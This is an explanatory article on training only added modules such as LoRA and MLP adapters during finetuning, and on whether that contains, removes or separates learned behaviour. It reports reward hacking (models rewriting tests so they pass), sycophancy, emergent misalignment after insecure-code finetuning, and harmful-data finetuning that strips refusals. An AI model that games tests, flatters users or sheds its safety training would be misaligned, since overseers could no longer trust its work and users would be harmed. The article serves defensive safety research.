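# Confining finetuning updates to an added module, and how well this localises learned behaviour

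## What does it mean to confine learning to an added module?

Finetuning is the further training of a neural network that has already had a long, general round of training. A company that wants a language model to write better code, for example, usually starts with an existing general model and trains it further on examples of coding. The model can learn more from those examples than anyone meant to teach. It may get better at code and also learn to cheat on the tests that grade the code, and both changes end up in the same billions of numbers, where they are hard to tell apart.

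One proposed safeguard is to freeze the original model, attach a small set of new parameters, and train only those. Whatever the model learns is then supposed to sit in a known place, where the developer can inspect it, switch it off or delete it. How well this works depends on what "sit in a known place" means, and it could mean at least three things.

### How training works with a frozen model

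A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by matrices of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training runs the network on an example and computes a loss, a single number that grows as the output gets worse. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise as that parameter increases. Training then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next examples.

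Full finetuning updates every parameter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, the old parameters plus a change. The change has as many entries as the model has parameters, which is 175 billion for GPT-3, the largest model in their experiments. A frozen parameter is still used in computation but is not updated. The frozen original is called the base model, and the new parameters attached to it form an added module, or adapter. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for such methods, defines training as finding the new parameters Φ that minimise the loss L(D; {Θ, Φ}) on the dataset D while the base model's parameters Θ stay frozen. The definition also allows Φ to be a chosen subset of the old weights. Methods of that kind save memory too, but they overwrite old values, so there is no separate module to remove afterwards.

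The experiments on this safeguard mostly use two kinds of module. One is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, so that a layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and the small dimension they share is the rank. A 4096 by 4096 matrix W has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, which makes 131,072 trainable parameters, or 0.78% of the number in W. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. (They also multiply BAx by a constant, which affects tuning but not the argument here.) They hypothesised that a new task requires only a simple change, even to a large matrix, and found that on GPT-3 a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices with 12,288 dimensions.

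The other kind is the MLP adapter. Each layer of a Transformer, the standard architecture of language models, contains a small feed-forward network, the MLP, that processes the text one position at a time. An MLP adapter runs a second, much smaller network beside it and adds the two outputs, so the layer computes MLP(x) + g(x). Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use

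g(x) = W_down( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x ).

Here W_gate and W_up each map x to a few hidden units, SiLU is a smooth curve that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and rises for positive ones, ⊙ multiplies the two results unit by unit, and W_down maps the product back to full size. W_down starts at zero, so this module too has no effect at first. With 64 hidden units in each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, the module has 28.3 million parameters, roughly 0.35% of the base. It differs from LoRA in its use of SiLU. BAx is a linear function of the layer's input, whereas a hidden unit in g can respond to some inputs and output almost nothing for others.

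Ablation means switching a module off so that it contributes nothing to the computation. Ablating a LoRA module means setting BA to zero, or subtracting it from W if it has already been merged, and ablating an MLP adapter means setting W_down to zero. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) ran an early ablation test in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*. They added small modules to every layer of BERT, a text model from Google, and trained them on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Removing the modules from any single layer lowered performance by at most 2%, but removing all of them dropped accuracy to 37%, which a program could match by always giving the most common answer. The skill therefore depended on the modules jointly, and someone who tested only one layer at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered much.

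### A worked example

In a small example, a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its frozen matrix W is the 2 by 2 identity, so it passes every input through unchanged. The new task has one training example, in which the input (0,1) should produce the output (1,1). The layer also has a rank-1 LoRA module in which A is the row (0,1) and B starts as the column (0,0), the zero initialisation that Hu and colleagues prescribe.

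At first the layer outputs (0,1), which is too low by 1 in the first position. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for B is (−1,0). The gradient for A is zero because B is still zero. One step of size 1 gives B = (1,0), and the layer now produces the correct output for the training example. The product BA has a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere, so it only adds the second input to the first output.

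| Input | Output, module off | Output, module on |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1), the training example | (0,1) | (1,1) |
| (1,1), never trained on | (1,1) | (2,1) |
| (1,0), never trained on | (1,0) | (1,0) |

The change in the middle row was unintended. It happened because the module responds to any input with a nonzero value in its second position, including (1,1).

It is worth asking what full finetuning would have done from the same start. The gradient for W has a −1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, so one step of the same size puts a 1 in the top right corner of W itself, and all three outputs come out exactly as in the table. Here confinement made no difference to what the layer learned. It decided where the 1 went. (In a large network a small module does limit what training can reach, so the two methods usually give different models, but the limit is on size and has nothing to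 do with good or bad behaviour.)

The weakest of the three meanings is *containment*, which means that only the module's parameters changed. This is true by construction and can be checked by comparing the base weights before and after finetuning. Containment only describes where the update is stored. While the module is on, it alters the inputs to every later layer, so a model with an untouched base can still behave differently on inputs far from the new task. The worrying case is emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on narrowly harmful data produces broadly harmful behaviour.

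*Removability* is the claim that the learned behaviour disappears when the module is switched off. In the example this follows from containment. Finetuning changed nothing else, so switching the module off gives back the base model, as the middle column of the table shows. In practice, finetuning sometimes changes parts of the model outside the module too. Houlsby and colleagues also retrained BERT's layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside each layer, and its final classification layer, so removing their adapters alone did not restore the original BERT. Removal also takes away only what finetuning added, so if the base model already had some tendency to cheat, that tendency remains.

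*Separation* is much more demanding, because it requires a given module to hold the unwanted part of what the model learned while the wanted part is stored elsewhere. Suppose the developer wants the new answer to (0,1) but regards the new answer to (1,1) as a harmful side effect. Switching the module off removes both, and no smaller piece can be removed instead, because the same 1 produces both answers. In a linear layer, no training method could have avoided this. The input (1,1) is the sum of (1,0) and (0,1), so any matrix that leaves (1,0) unchanged and sends (0,1) to (1,1) must send (1,1) to (2,1). Real networks are not linear and could in principle treat the two inputs differently, but freezing the base does nothing to encourage this during training.

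A developer can therefore have perfect containment and perfect removability without any separation. Claims that an adapter "localises" a behaviour often shift from these two easy senses of the word to the hard one, separation. Most experimental work since 2024 is about separation.

### One module or a pair

The simplest design puts the whole new task into one module. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (Konduru, 2026) formalises this by splitting the model's parameters into a fixed core θ and a behavioural part φ, which training may change. An "unload" operator maps (θ, φ) to (θ, ∅), which restores the original model because θ never changed. The paper scores recovery as 1 − D_after/D_before, where D is the divergence between the original model's output probabilities and those of the modified model, measured after and before the rollback. A score of 1 means complete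 recovery, which the module-based models reach to within numerical precision.

Identical parameters give identical outputs, so the measurement confirms that the software detached the module correctly but isn't evidence about learning. Konduru claims, by contrast, that nobody can reliably undo full finetuning if no one kept a copy of the old weights. A developer who did keep a copy can roll back a fully finetuned model just as exactly. The advantage of a single module over a saved copy is mostly convenience. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA shrank the file stored for each GPT-3 task from 350 GB to 35 MB, and that operators can swap modules on a running system. The module also gives an investigator fewer parameters to examine. But the developer can only remove it as a whole, so getting rid of the cheating also means losing the coding skill.

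The pair design is meant to avoid that choice, and so far it has mainly been used against reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, called the reward. Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend, for example by rewriting a test so that it always passes instead of solving the problem. Developers can look for this with a monitor, a classifier that flags training examples containing unwanted behaviour, but monitors miss some of these examples, sometimes systematically.

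In the pair design, the developer attaches two modules to the frozen base. The kept module stays in the deployed model, while the discarded module is meant to learn the unwanted behaviour and is removed before release. In GRAFT, the method of Ward and colleagues, each layer computes MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x), where g_R is the kept module and g_F the discarded one. Containment still holds for the two together, and switching off both still restores the base model. The usefulness of the design depends on separation, because the released model is the base plus g_R. It retains any cheating that g_R has learned and loses any skill that ended up in g_F.

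Attaching two modules does not by itself make them learn different things. If the small layer from earlier has two free matrices in place of BA, it computes (W + Δ₁ + Δ₂)x. The loss depends only on the sum of the two matrices, so both receive the same gradient. A step of size ½ puts ½ in the top right corner of each, which gives the correct sum. With either one switched off, the input (0,1) gives (½,1), so half the behaviour remains whichever module the developer discards. Ward and colleagues use the general form of this argument to explain why they chose MLP adapters after finding that a pair of LoRA modules localised the behaviour less well. The outputs of two LoRA modules on one matrix are added together, and Ward and colleagues expect a weaker version of the same drift toward similar contents to build up even at low rank. Two MLP adapters have separate hidden units and do not share a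 matrix. This account is plausible, but it explains only why a LoRA pair starts at a disadvantage. Training still needs a way to push the unwanted behaviour into one module and keep it out of the other. The main candidate is gradient routing, which chooses which parameters each training example's gradient may update.

### Where the idea came from

Added modules were first used to prevent forgetting. A network that trains on a second task tends to lose the first, so Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, froze the trained network and added a new network, or "column", for each new task. Each new column could read the features of the old ones. The old columns never changed, so forgetting was impossible, but the model grew with every task, and someone had to specify the task so that the model used the right column. Houlsby and colleagues shrank the addition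 to a pair of small bottleneck networks in each layer. According to the survey *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024), this was the first use of adapters for transfer learning in language processing, and it built on earlier modules for images by Rebuffi and colleagues. On GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, the adapters scored 80.0 against 80.4 for full finetuning, while training 3.6% as many parameters per task. However, they sat in the main path of the computation, and Hu and colleagues measured delays of 20% to 30% from such adapters when GPT-2 medium processed one short text at a time. LoRA avoids the delay because an operator can add BA to W before deployment. These papers were concerned with forgetting, storage and speed, and none set out to control what a model learns.

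*Selective modularity*, a research agenda from 2025, proposes using labels to decide which part of a network learns from which data, while leaving the loss unchanged. Ordinary supervision shapes behaviour by changing the training data or the loss, and doesn't control how the network is organised internally. The agenda's argument starts from oversight that catches only some bad behaviour. If bad behaviour is rewarded and can become harder to detect in small steps, penalising whatever the monitor catches creates a gradient toward bad behaviour that the monitor misses. The agenda compares this to a teacher who is poor at spotting cheats and has to choose between stopping the ones she catches at the midterms and saving her countermeasures for the final exam. Waiting creates no such gradient. In a network, waiting means letting the behaviour develop in a known place and removing it after training.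 The agenda concedes that the developer gives up some power to shape behaviour during training.

The hoped-for gains extend well beyond reward hacking. If a model can only learn about a topic in one region, interpretability researchers have less of the network to search. Deleting that region might remove a dangerous capability thoroughly enough that hostile finetuning would not quickly restore it, and a developer could test this before release. With only a few labelled examples, learning from similar unlabelled examples might also end up in the same region, which would help most where people can't label everything. The agenda also proposes access control, with advanced virology switched on for trusted scientists and off for everyone else. Another proposed project is close to what GRAFT later tried: let a model learn to reward hack in one part of the network, then remove that part.

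The paper describes supervising a network's internals as cruder than training on behaviour, and acknowledges that the useful kinds of structure may reduce performance too much. Some abilities may also be impossible to separate, a problem it calls entanglement. For example, a small network trained to compress and redraw the handwritten digits 0 to 4 could also redraw 5 to 9 accurately. The paper is more cautious about finetuning than about training from scratch, because by then the structure of a model's internals is largely settled and there is less left to influence. For finetuning, it briefly suggests "localizing further learning updates to an auxiliary submodule".

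## Does training only an added module leave the model's safety behaviour unchanged?

Finetuning only a very small added module can weaken a model's refusals and make it give harmful answers on subjects that the training data never covered. If the module holds everything that finetuning added, unloading it restores the base model exactly, along with any safety training it had.

### Exact rollback

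Konduru used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for the rollback test described earlier. The main measure was Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and increases as they become more different. Konduru counted values below 10⁻⁶ as exact recovery.

Direct changes to the weights, with no saved copy to restore, did far worse, but the comparison gave them little chance. Konduru perturbed the weights at three intensities, and the divergence for the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 0.355 at the lowest to 15.581 at the highest. At the highest, a related measure that cannot exceed 0.693 reached 0.691, so the altered model's predictions had almost nothing in common with the original's. That looks more like a broken model than a finetuned one. (The paper also disagrees with itself on how much of such changes rollback undid. One table gives zero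 recovery, and another gives 30%, 40% and 10% for models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.)

Exact recovery after full removal follows from the definition, so the measurements of partial removal are more informative. As Konduru removed more of the module, the divergence climbed from about 0.01 to 18.6 and then fell, dropping below 10⁻⁶ at an elimination rate of 0.6. Removing half of a module therefore doesn't reliably undo half of the change. Konduru also says that rollback does nothing to make a module's behaviour correct or aligned while the module is active.

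### Misbehaviour far from the training data

Suppose training takes one small step of size η on an example x. For some other input x′, the loss on the desired answer changes by approximately

−η ∇L(x′) · ∇L(x),

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results. If the total is negative, the loss on x′ rises and the good answer becomes less likely. Freezing the base removes the base's parameters from the sum. The module's parameters stay in it, and nothing about freezing makes their contribution zero.

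Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that finetuning a model on insecure code can make it misaligned in conversations unrelated to code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes their training data as 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, with no comments mentioning the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) lists the resulting behaviours, including praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. About 20% of responses were misaligned for OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 50% for the later GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. The Qwen figure is the most relevant here because that model was finetuned through rank-32 LoRA modules.

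Later work found much higher rates in small open models. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, attached rank-32 LoRA modules to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained them on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in one of four domains. They asked the trained models 24 open-ended questions, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. Answers that scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence counted as misaligned. Before this training, the model gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time.

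| Training domain | General questions, after harmful data | General questions, after matched harmless data | Questions in the training domain, after harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 1.34% | 51.60% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 0.33% | 22.73% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 0.00% | 51.73% |
| Security | 26.25% | 0.12% | 16.83% |

After the legal and security training, the model misbehaved more often on general questions than on questions from its training domain, partly because 32% of the legal answers and 44% of the security answers were too incoherent to count. Each figure comes from a single run. Still, the difference from training on harmless data is large in three of the four domains, and the base weights were frozen throughout.

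Training a smaller module does not necessarily make the learned behaviour spread less. Kaczér and colleagues credit Turner and colleagues and Soligo and colleagues (both 2025) with showing that rank-1 LoRA modules in only a few layers consistently produced emergent misalignment, even in models with half a billion parameters. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 module trained on risky financial advice.

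A rank-1 module for the 4096 by 4096 matrix in the earlier example has only 8,192 parameters. Its form gives some idea of why so few are enough. At rank 1, the module always adds the same vector B to the layer's output, scaled by the single number Ax. The addition is zero only when Ax is zero. Later layers can respond to the added vector in different ways, but the module itself has very little capacity to encode a rule for when to add it.

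In one experiment, training only a small added module produced more misalignment than full finetuning. Drake and Eberstadt trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code both ways, starting from the same weights. The misalignment rate was 3.4% with low-rank LoRA and 0.3% with full finetuning. They also estimated a direction in the model's activations (the numbers passed between its layers) that separates misaligned from aligned responses. Rank-1 LoRA shifted the activations toward misalignment along this direction (cosine +0.17), while full finetuning shifted them slightly the other way (cosine −0.10).

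Their explanation is that behaving like a generally malicious character is an easy way to lower the loss on insecure code. A small module relies on that shortcut, whereas full finetuning has enough capacity to learn the coding habit without the malicious character. This fits a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Kaczér and colleagues, that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the parameters than becoming misaligned on only one topic.

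The result is narrow, though. Drake and Eberstadt studied one model family, ran some conditions only once, and used twice the learning rate for full finetuning. When they switched to openly bad medical advice, full finetuning produced broad misalignment too, at about 22% to 24%. Their work makes it hard to assume that modules are safer, though it doesn't show that they are riskier in general.

It is also unclear how reliably the effect can be measured. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice were enough to realign a misaligned model. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of this quick recovery disappeared once the lengths matched. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which re-scoring identical outputs with a different judge or threshold substantially changed the measured rate. Comparing percentages across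 papers is therefore risky. A difference between the results for harmful and harmless data is better evidence when both come from one paper and are scored the same way.

### Traces on unrelated text

A module can also change what happens inside the model without producing an obviously bad answer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a way to detect this. The researchers ran a model before and after finetuning on 10,000 samples of text unrelated to the finetuning topic. At a middle layer they computed

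δ_j = h_j(finetuned) − h_j(base)

for each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), where h_j is the activation at position j, and averaged the result over the samples. If finetuning had changed the model only on its own topic, the average should contain little about that topic.

The difference between the finetuned and original models' activations, δ, contained a good deal of information about the finetuning. The researchers read it with Patchscope, a technique that converts an activation into words the model associates with it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers added an enlarged δ to the activations while the model was writing, a harmless request for a joke produced a pitch for high-growth stocks. The experiments covered 33 finetuned versions of seven models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.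 An automated investigator built on GPT-5 tried to identify what each model had learned. With access to these readings, it did more than twice as well as investigators that could only chat with the models at naming the general objective, and over 30 times better on the specifics.

For a detachable module, δ is the difference between the model's activations with the module on and with it off. A developer can compute it at any time without keeping a second model, which makes the traces useful for inspection. The traces are also direct evidence that the change reaches unrelated inputs. When the researchers removed this constant shift from the activations, the finetuned model got worse on its finetuning data and better on unrelated text. In related work, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activation changes on training prompts overlapped to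 a moderate or high degree with those on unrelated evaluation prompts.

The traces may be weaker after ordinary, varied finetuning. The suspected cause in the trace study is overfitting to data in which every example concerns the same thing. Mixing pretraining text into the finetuning data removed most of the effect, but sometimes the model then learned the intended material less well.

### Lost refusals

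Emergent misalignment mostly concerns bad answers to harmless questions. Rao and colleagues also ran StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, and saw no strong effect. Older work covers the separate question of whether a finetuned model still refuses harmful requests.

According to *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that finetuning on only a few adversarial examples can compromise a model's safety training, and that harmless data can also degrade it, though less severely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that finetuning with LoRA can weaken refusals too.

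More recent results on harmless data are mixed. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA finetuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially reduced safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless LoRA finetuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. The two studies used different models and data, and it is unclear which of these differences matters. A developer who knows only that the data are harmless and the base model is frozen therefore can't predict whether safety will improve or worsen.

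Training on harmful data much more clearly weakens safety behaviour, even when only the added module is trained. In the Llama study, when 5% of the training examples were explicitly harmful questions with answers, attacks on the LoRA-tuned models succeeded 94% to 96% of the time. SaLoRA, a variant that constrains the module's update using a "safety subspace" of the weights, raised refusals to 99% after harmless training, but after training on the poisoned data it only lowered the attack success rate to 84% on Llama and 88% on Qwen.

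### A gate that learns when to stay closed

If the trouble is that the module acts on every input, one remedy is to design it so that it can output zero. Signe Talla, Grave and Jégou (2025) did this in *Neutral Residues* to teach a mostly English model a new language without making its English worse, which is a milder version of the problem of keeping safety behaviour unchanged.

They began by adding an MLP adapter g beside the feed-forward network in each layer, which increased the number of parameters by about 20%. They first penalised the adapter's output whenever the input was English. This reduced forgetting but also impaired learning of the new language. They found that the rows of the adapter's internal gating matrix had become too similar. They interpret this to mean that the hidden units were all being used to distinguish English from the new language, which left little capacity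 for learning the language itself.

So they moved that job to a separate gate. Each layer then computes, in effect,

MLP(x) + r(x) g(x), with r(x) = max(0, w · x),

where w is a learned list of weights. When w · x is negative or zero, r(x) is exactly zero and the layer behaves like the base model's layer. If this happens in every layer and at every position of a text, the model's output on that text is exactly the base model's. This amounts to unloading the module for one input at a time. It depends on what the gate has learned, however, so nobody can guarantee it in advance for a new input.

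The training objective is

L = L_LM + α L_local.

L_LM is the usual next-token prediction loss. L_local, which applies only to English text, is the average size of the adapters' outputs, measured as the sum of absolute values divided by the width of the model. The main setting for α was 0.01. About 10% of the training text was English, taken from Wikipedia because developers often don't have a model's original training data. The output matrix of g started at zero, and the other adapter matrices started with unusually small random values, which kept the model close to the base for longer.

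Signe Talla and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on about 26 billion tokens for each language. The scores below are averages over several question-answering and text-completion benchmarks. In each cell, the first number is for English and the second for the new language.

| Method | French | Danish | Hungarian | Slovak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.2 / 44.6 | 53.2 / 38.1 | 53.2 / 33.1 | 53.2 / 35.2 |
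| Full finetuning | 49.8 / 49.9 | 47.2 / 42.8 | 45.9 / 38.5 | 46.4 / 39.2 |
| LoRA | 51.2 / 44.9 | 48.5 / 41.9 | 48.6 / 38.0 | 48.2 / 38.4 |
| Ordinary adapters | 52.8 / 46.0 | 50.9 / 42.3 | 52.0 / 38.4 | 47.8 / 37.7 |
| Neutral Residues | 53.3 / 48.2 | 52.0 / 42.9 | 52.6 / 38.8 | 51.5 / 38.6 |

Averaged over the four languages, English scores fell by 4.1 points with LoRA and by 0.9 with Neutral Residues, which also learned the new language slightly better. The drop with LoRA happened even though no base weight had changed.

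Most of the benefit seems to come from the gate. In tests on a smaller English model learning French, the model scored 46.4 on English and 42.8 on French with the gate alone, and 45.3 and 42.4 with the penalty alone. Using both gave 47.1 and 43.6 at α = 0.01, but 46.1 and 42.9 at α = 0.1. The differences from adding the penalty to the gate are so small and irregular that they may well be noise.

This would be harder to do for safety. Danish and English differ in almost every word, so a gate can easily tell them apart. But a question about what to do with spare cash looks a lot like a question in a financial finetuning set, so the gate would have to stay closed for many inputs that resemble its training data. Signe Talla and colleagues tested language ability but not refusals or misalignment.

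### Penalties, projections and mixed-in examples

The other approach keeps an ordinary module and changes how it is trained. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared seven such methods on two tasks. In both tasks, the developer has a small set of examples of good behaviour that doesn't cover every situation in which the bad behaviour might appear.

One task was to train Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice while staying aligned on everything else. The bad advice stands in for any behaviour that is acceptable in one setting and dangerous outside it. The good examples were about 300 helpful, harmless and honest answers. A judge scored responses from 0 to 100, and any score below 80 counted as misaligned, because the original model never scored below that.

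The other task taught Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics but also more sycophantic. It began confirming false claims even about problems it answered correctly when asked directly. For this task, the good examples showed the assistant rejecting false claims about capital cities.

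The simplest method was to mix the good examples into the training data. On the medical task, this slightly lowered general alignment. Giving the examples more weight raised alignment, but the model learned less of the task.

A KL penalty worked better. It increases the loss as the model's output probabilities on the good examples move away from the original model's. Kaczér and colleagues point out that a detachable module can be switched off to provide the original model for comparison, so no second copy is needed. The two best trade-offs on the medical task came from the KL penalty and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the aligned answer in pairs of aligned and misaligned answers.

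Gradient projection was the most successful method on the sycophancy task. It acts on the product of gradients given earlier. If g is the gradient from the new task and a is the gradient from the good examples, training uses

g − (g · a / a · a) a

in place of g. The result is at right angles to a, so to a first approximation a small step along it leaves the loss on the good examples unchanged. The protection covers those examples and whatever behaves like them. It says nothing about inputs whose gradients point elsewhere. A KL penalty and a penalty on changes to the model's internal activations also looked promising on this task, but the results varied widely over six training runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

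Two methods designed for LoRA did poorly. O-LoRA trains separate modules for the new task and the good examples and keeps their low-rank subspaces orthogonal. It performed so badly that Azarbal and colleagues left it out of their plots. Safe LoRA is applied after training and needs no examples. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains that Safe LoRA takes the difference between a model's weights with and without safety training and treats it as a safety subspace. It then projects the module's update onto that subspace wherever the original and projected updates differ too much. Safe LoRA trailed the other plotted methods on the medical task and did badly on sycophancy. To explain the sycophancy result, Azarbal and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach refusal while making sycophancy worse, so the subspace could point the wrong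 way for that trait.

Their toy experiment shows most clearly how hard it is to protect behaviour with a few examples. They taught Gemma2-2b-it to assign colours to points according to a trigger word from one of seven categories, such as foods, animals or positive emotions, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then reversed the colours for positive emotions only and finetuned on that category alone. Accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding one trigger from another category to the finetuning data usually restored accuracy on that trigger but on little else. With five triggers from one category, accuracy began to recover in other categories too, but it recovered slowly for negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to positive emotions.

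Clarke (2025), in *Containing Spillover with Minimal Supervision*, calls this effect of training in one context on predictions in many others "spillover". The talk's abstract again reports that finetuning on limited alignment data fails to prevent spillover. The abstract lists several methods that did better, including a new one called Steering Weights, but gives no figures.

Kaczér and colleagues had more success with mixing. Adding 5% general instruction data, roughly 270 examples, cut general misalignment on the security data from 26.25% to 1.38%. Results were better on average when they left out refusals and chose examples to which a misaligned model assigned much lower probability than an aligned one did. This reduced the rate to between 0.30% and 1.48% in all four domains and barely affected what the model learned in the domain it was finetuned on. They used about as much data as Azarbal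 and colleagues did in their medical experiment, so the content of the examples probably matters more than their number. Azarbal and colleagues also found that a more diverse set of safety examples worked better.

The KL penalty seemed to interfere more with learning in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. It reduced general misalignment by about 90% in each domain, but in the code domain it also roughly halved the misaligned answers that the model was supposed to learn. On a synthetic algebra task that swapped the meanings of the arithmetic signs, ordinary finetuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while finetuning with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. The greater interference is probably largely because Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the task data itself, which directly opposes learning anything unusual,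 while Azarbal and colleagues applied it only to the separate good examples.

All these rates come from a fixed set of evaluation questions, so low rates can be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that appeared aligned after common countermeasures, including further training on harmless data, but misbehaved again when the questions contained cues from the original training context. A model with an added module may pass a general test and still misbehave when a question resembles the module's training data.

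Methods that block a particular direction can also backfire. Drake and Eberstadt found that finetuning at right angles to their misalignment direction reduced the broad effect of insecure code. They also cite Casademunt and colleagues (2025), who removed unwanted directions from the activations during training and cut that effect roughly tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. But when Drake and Eberstadt finetuned the full model on bad medical advice while steering it away from their misalignment direction, the misalignment rate rose from about 24% to about 50%, across three training seeds. Steering along random directions caused no such rise. Their explanation is that the malicious character was only a shortcut for learning insecure code, while for openly bad advice it was part of a solution spread more widely through the model, so blocking one direction left the rest in place.

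## What if a module that already holds the unwanted behaviour is attached during training?

Two modules that train together tend to learn the same things, and training them at different times avoids this. The developer first trains one module, the discarded module, on the unwanted behaviour alone, then freezes it and attaches it to the base model. With it switched on, the developer trains a second module, the kept module, on the new task. The developer deletes the discarded module before release.

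By design, the model therefore misbehaves from the start of task training. The kept module should then learn little of the misbehaviour, because the frozen module already produces it. Experiments with language models and image generators mostly support this, but the kept module often learns less of the wanted skill as well.

### What is left for the kept module to learn

In the two-input layer from the earlier example, the frozen matrix passes every input through unchanged, so (0,1) gives (0,1). Suppose the target output is now (1,2), so the error is (1,1). The extra 1 in the first position is the wanted skill, and the extra 1 in the second is the unwanted behaviour. If the kept module is a free matrix and the loss is half the squared error, one gradient step of size 1 teaches the module both.

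If a frozen module already adds (0,1) on this input, the layer outputs (0,2) and the error shrinks to (1,0). The same step now teaches the kept module only the wanted skill, and deleting the frozen module leaves (1,1). That is the ideal case, and small departures from it cause trouble:

| Frozen module adds | Error left for the kept module | Output after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1,1) | (1,2) |
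| (0,1), exactly the unwanted part | (1,0) | (1,1) |
| (0,½), too weak | (1,½) | (1,1½) |
| (½,1), with some of the wanted skill | (½,0) | (½,1) |
| (0,2), too strong | (1,−1) | (1,0) |

If the frozen module produces the unwanted behaviour too weakly, the kept module learns some of that behaviour as well. If the frozen module produces it too strongly, the kept module learns to counteract it, and once the frozen module is deleted, the model shows less of the behaviour than it did before training. Deletion also removes any part of the wanted skill that the frozen module holds.

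Language models use a different loss, but the effect is similar. For the word that comes next in the training text, the error at the model's output is 1 minus the probability the model gave that word. If that word is harmful and the frozen module raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.95, the error falls from 0.90 to 0.05, and the gradient for the kept module generally shrinks too.

All this assumes that the developer can name the unwanted behaviour in advance and has examples that show it without the wanted skill.

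### The first version, with security vectors

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, used this idea to protect Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. The module they discarded, which they called a "security vector", was a LoRA module. They finetuned the model's original weights rather than a second module to be kept, so deleting the LoRA module left a finetuned model, not the old one.

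They trained the module on 100 highly harmful exchanges from a collection that Anthropic had gathered by asking people to provoke bad answers. To help the module keep working when finetuning later changed the model's own weights, they also trained those weights on the harmful data, taking several module steps for each model step.

Zhou and colleagues then finetuned with the module on and tested with it off. GPT-3.5-turbo scored the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5. The original model's rate was 0%. Finetuning on 1,000 harmful examples without the module raised it to 55%, but finetuning with the module attached left it at 0%, even though they trained for longer with the module to give the model more opportunity to learn the harmful behaviour.

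The module also worked against training data that contained nothing overtly harmful. Finetuning on ten examples that taught the model to be an "absolutely obedient agent" raised the rate to 60% without the module, but the rate stayed at 0% when the module was attached. The protected model still introduced itself as the obedient agent, but it refused to explain how to shoplift. It could also still learn new facts. When Zhou and colleagues mixed 1,000 harmful examples with a task about 100 invented people, the protected model gave exact answers to all the questions about those people, compared with 97% for ordinary finetuning.

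These results are strong for such a small module, with some reservations. The overtly harmful finetuning data came from the same collection as the module's training data, though no example appeared in both. Protection weakened when finetuning used a learning rate of 0.005, five times the rate Zhou and colleagues had used to train the module, and recovered when they trained a new module at the higher rate. After training on the 1,000 harmful examples, scores on school mathematics fell from 22.2 to 20.5 with the module and to 19.6 without it. Either the model still learned something from those examples or the long training itself did some damage.

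### Supplying the behaviour with a prompt or a vector

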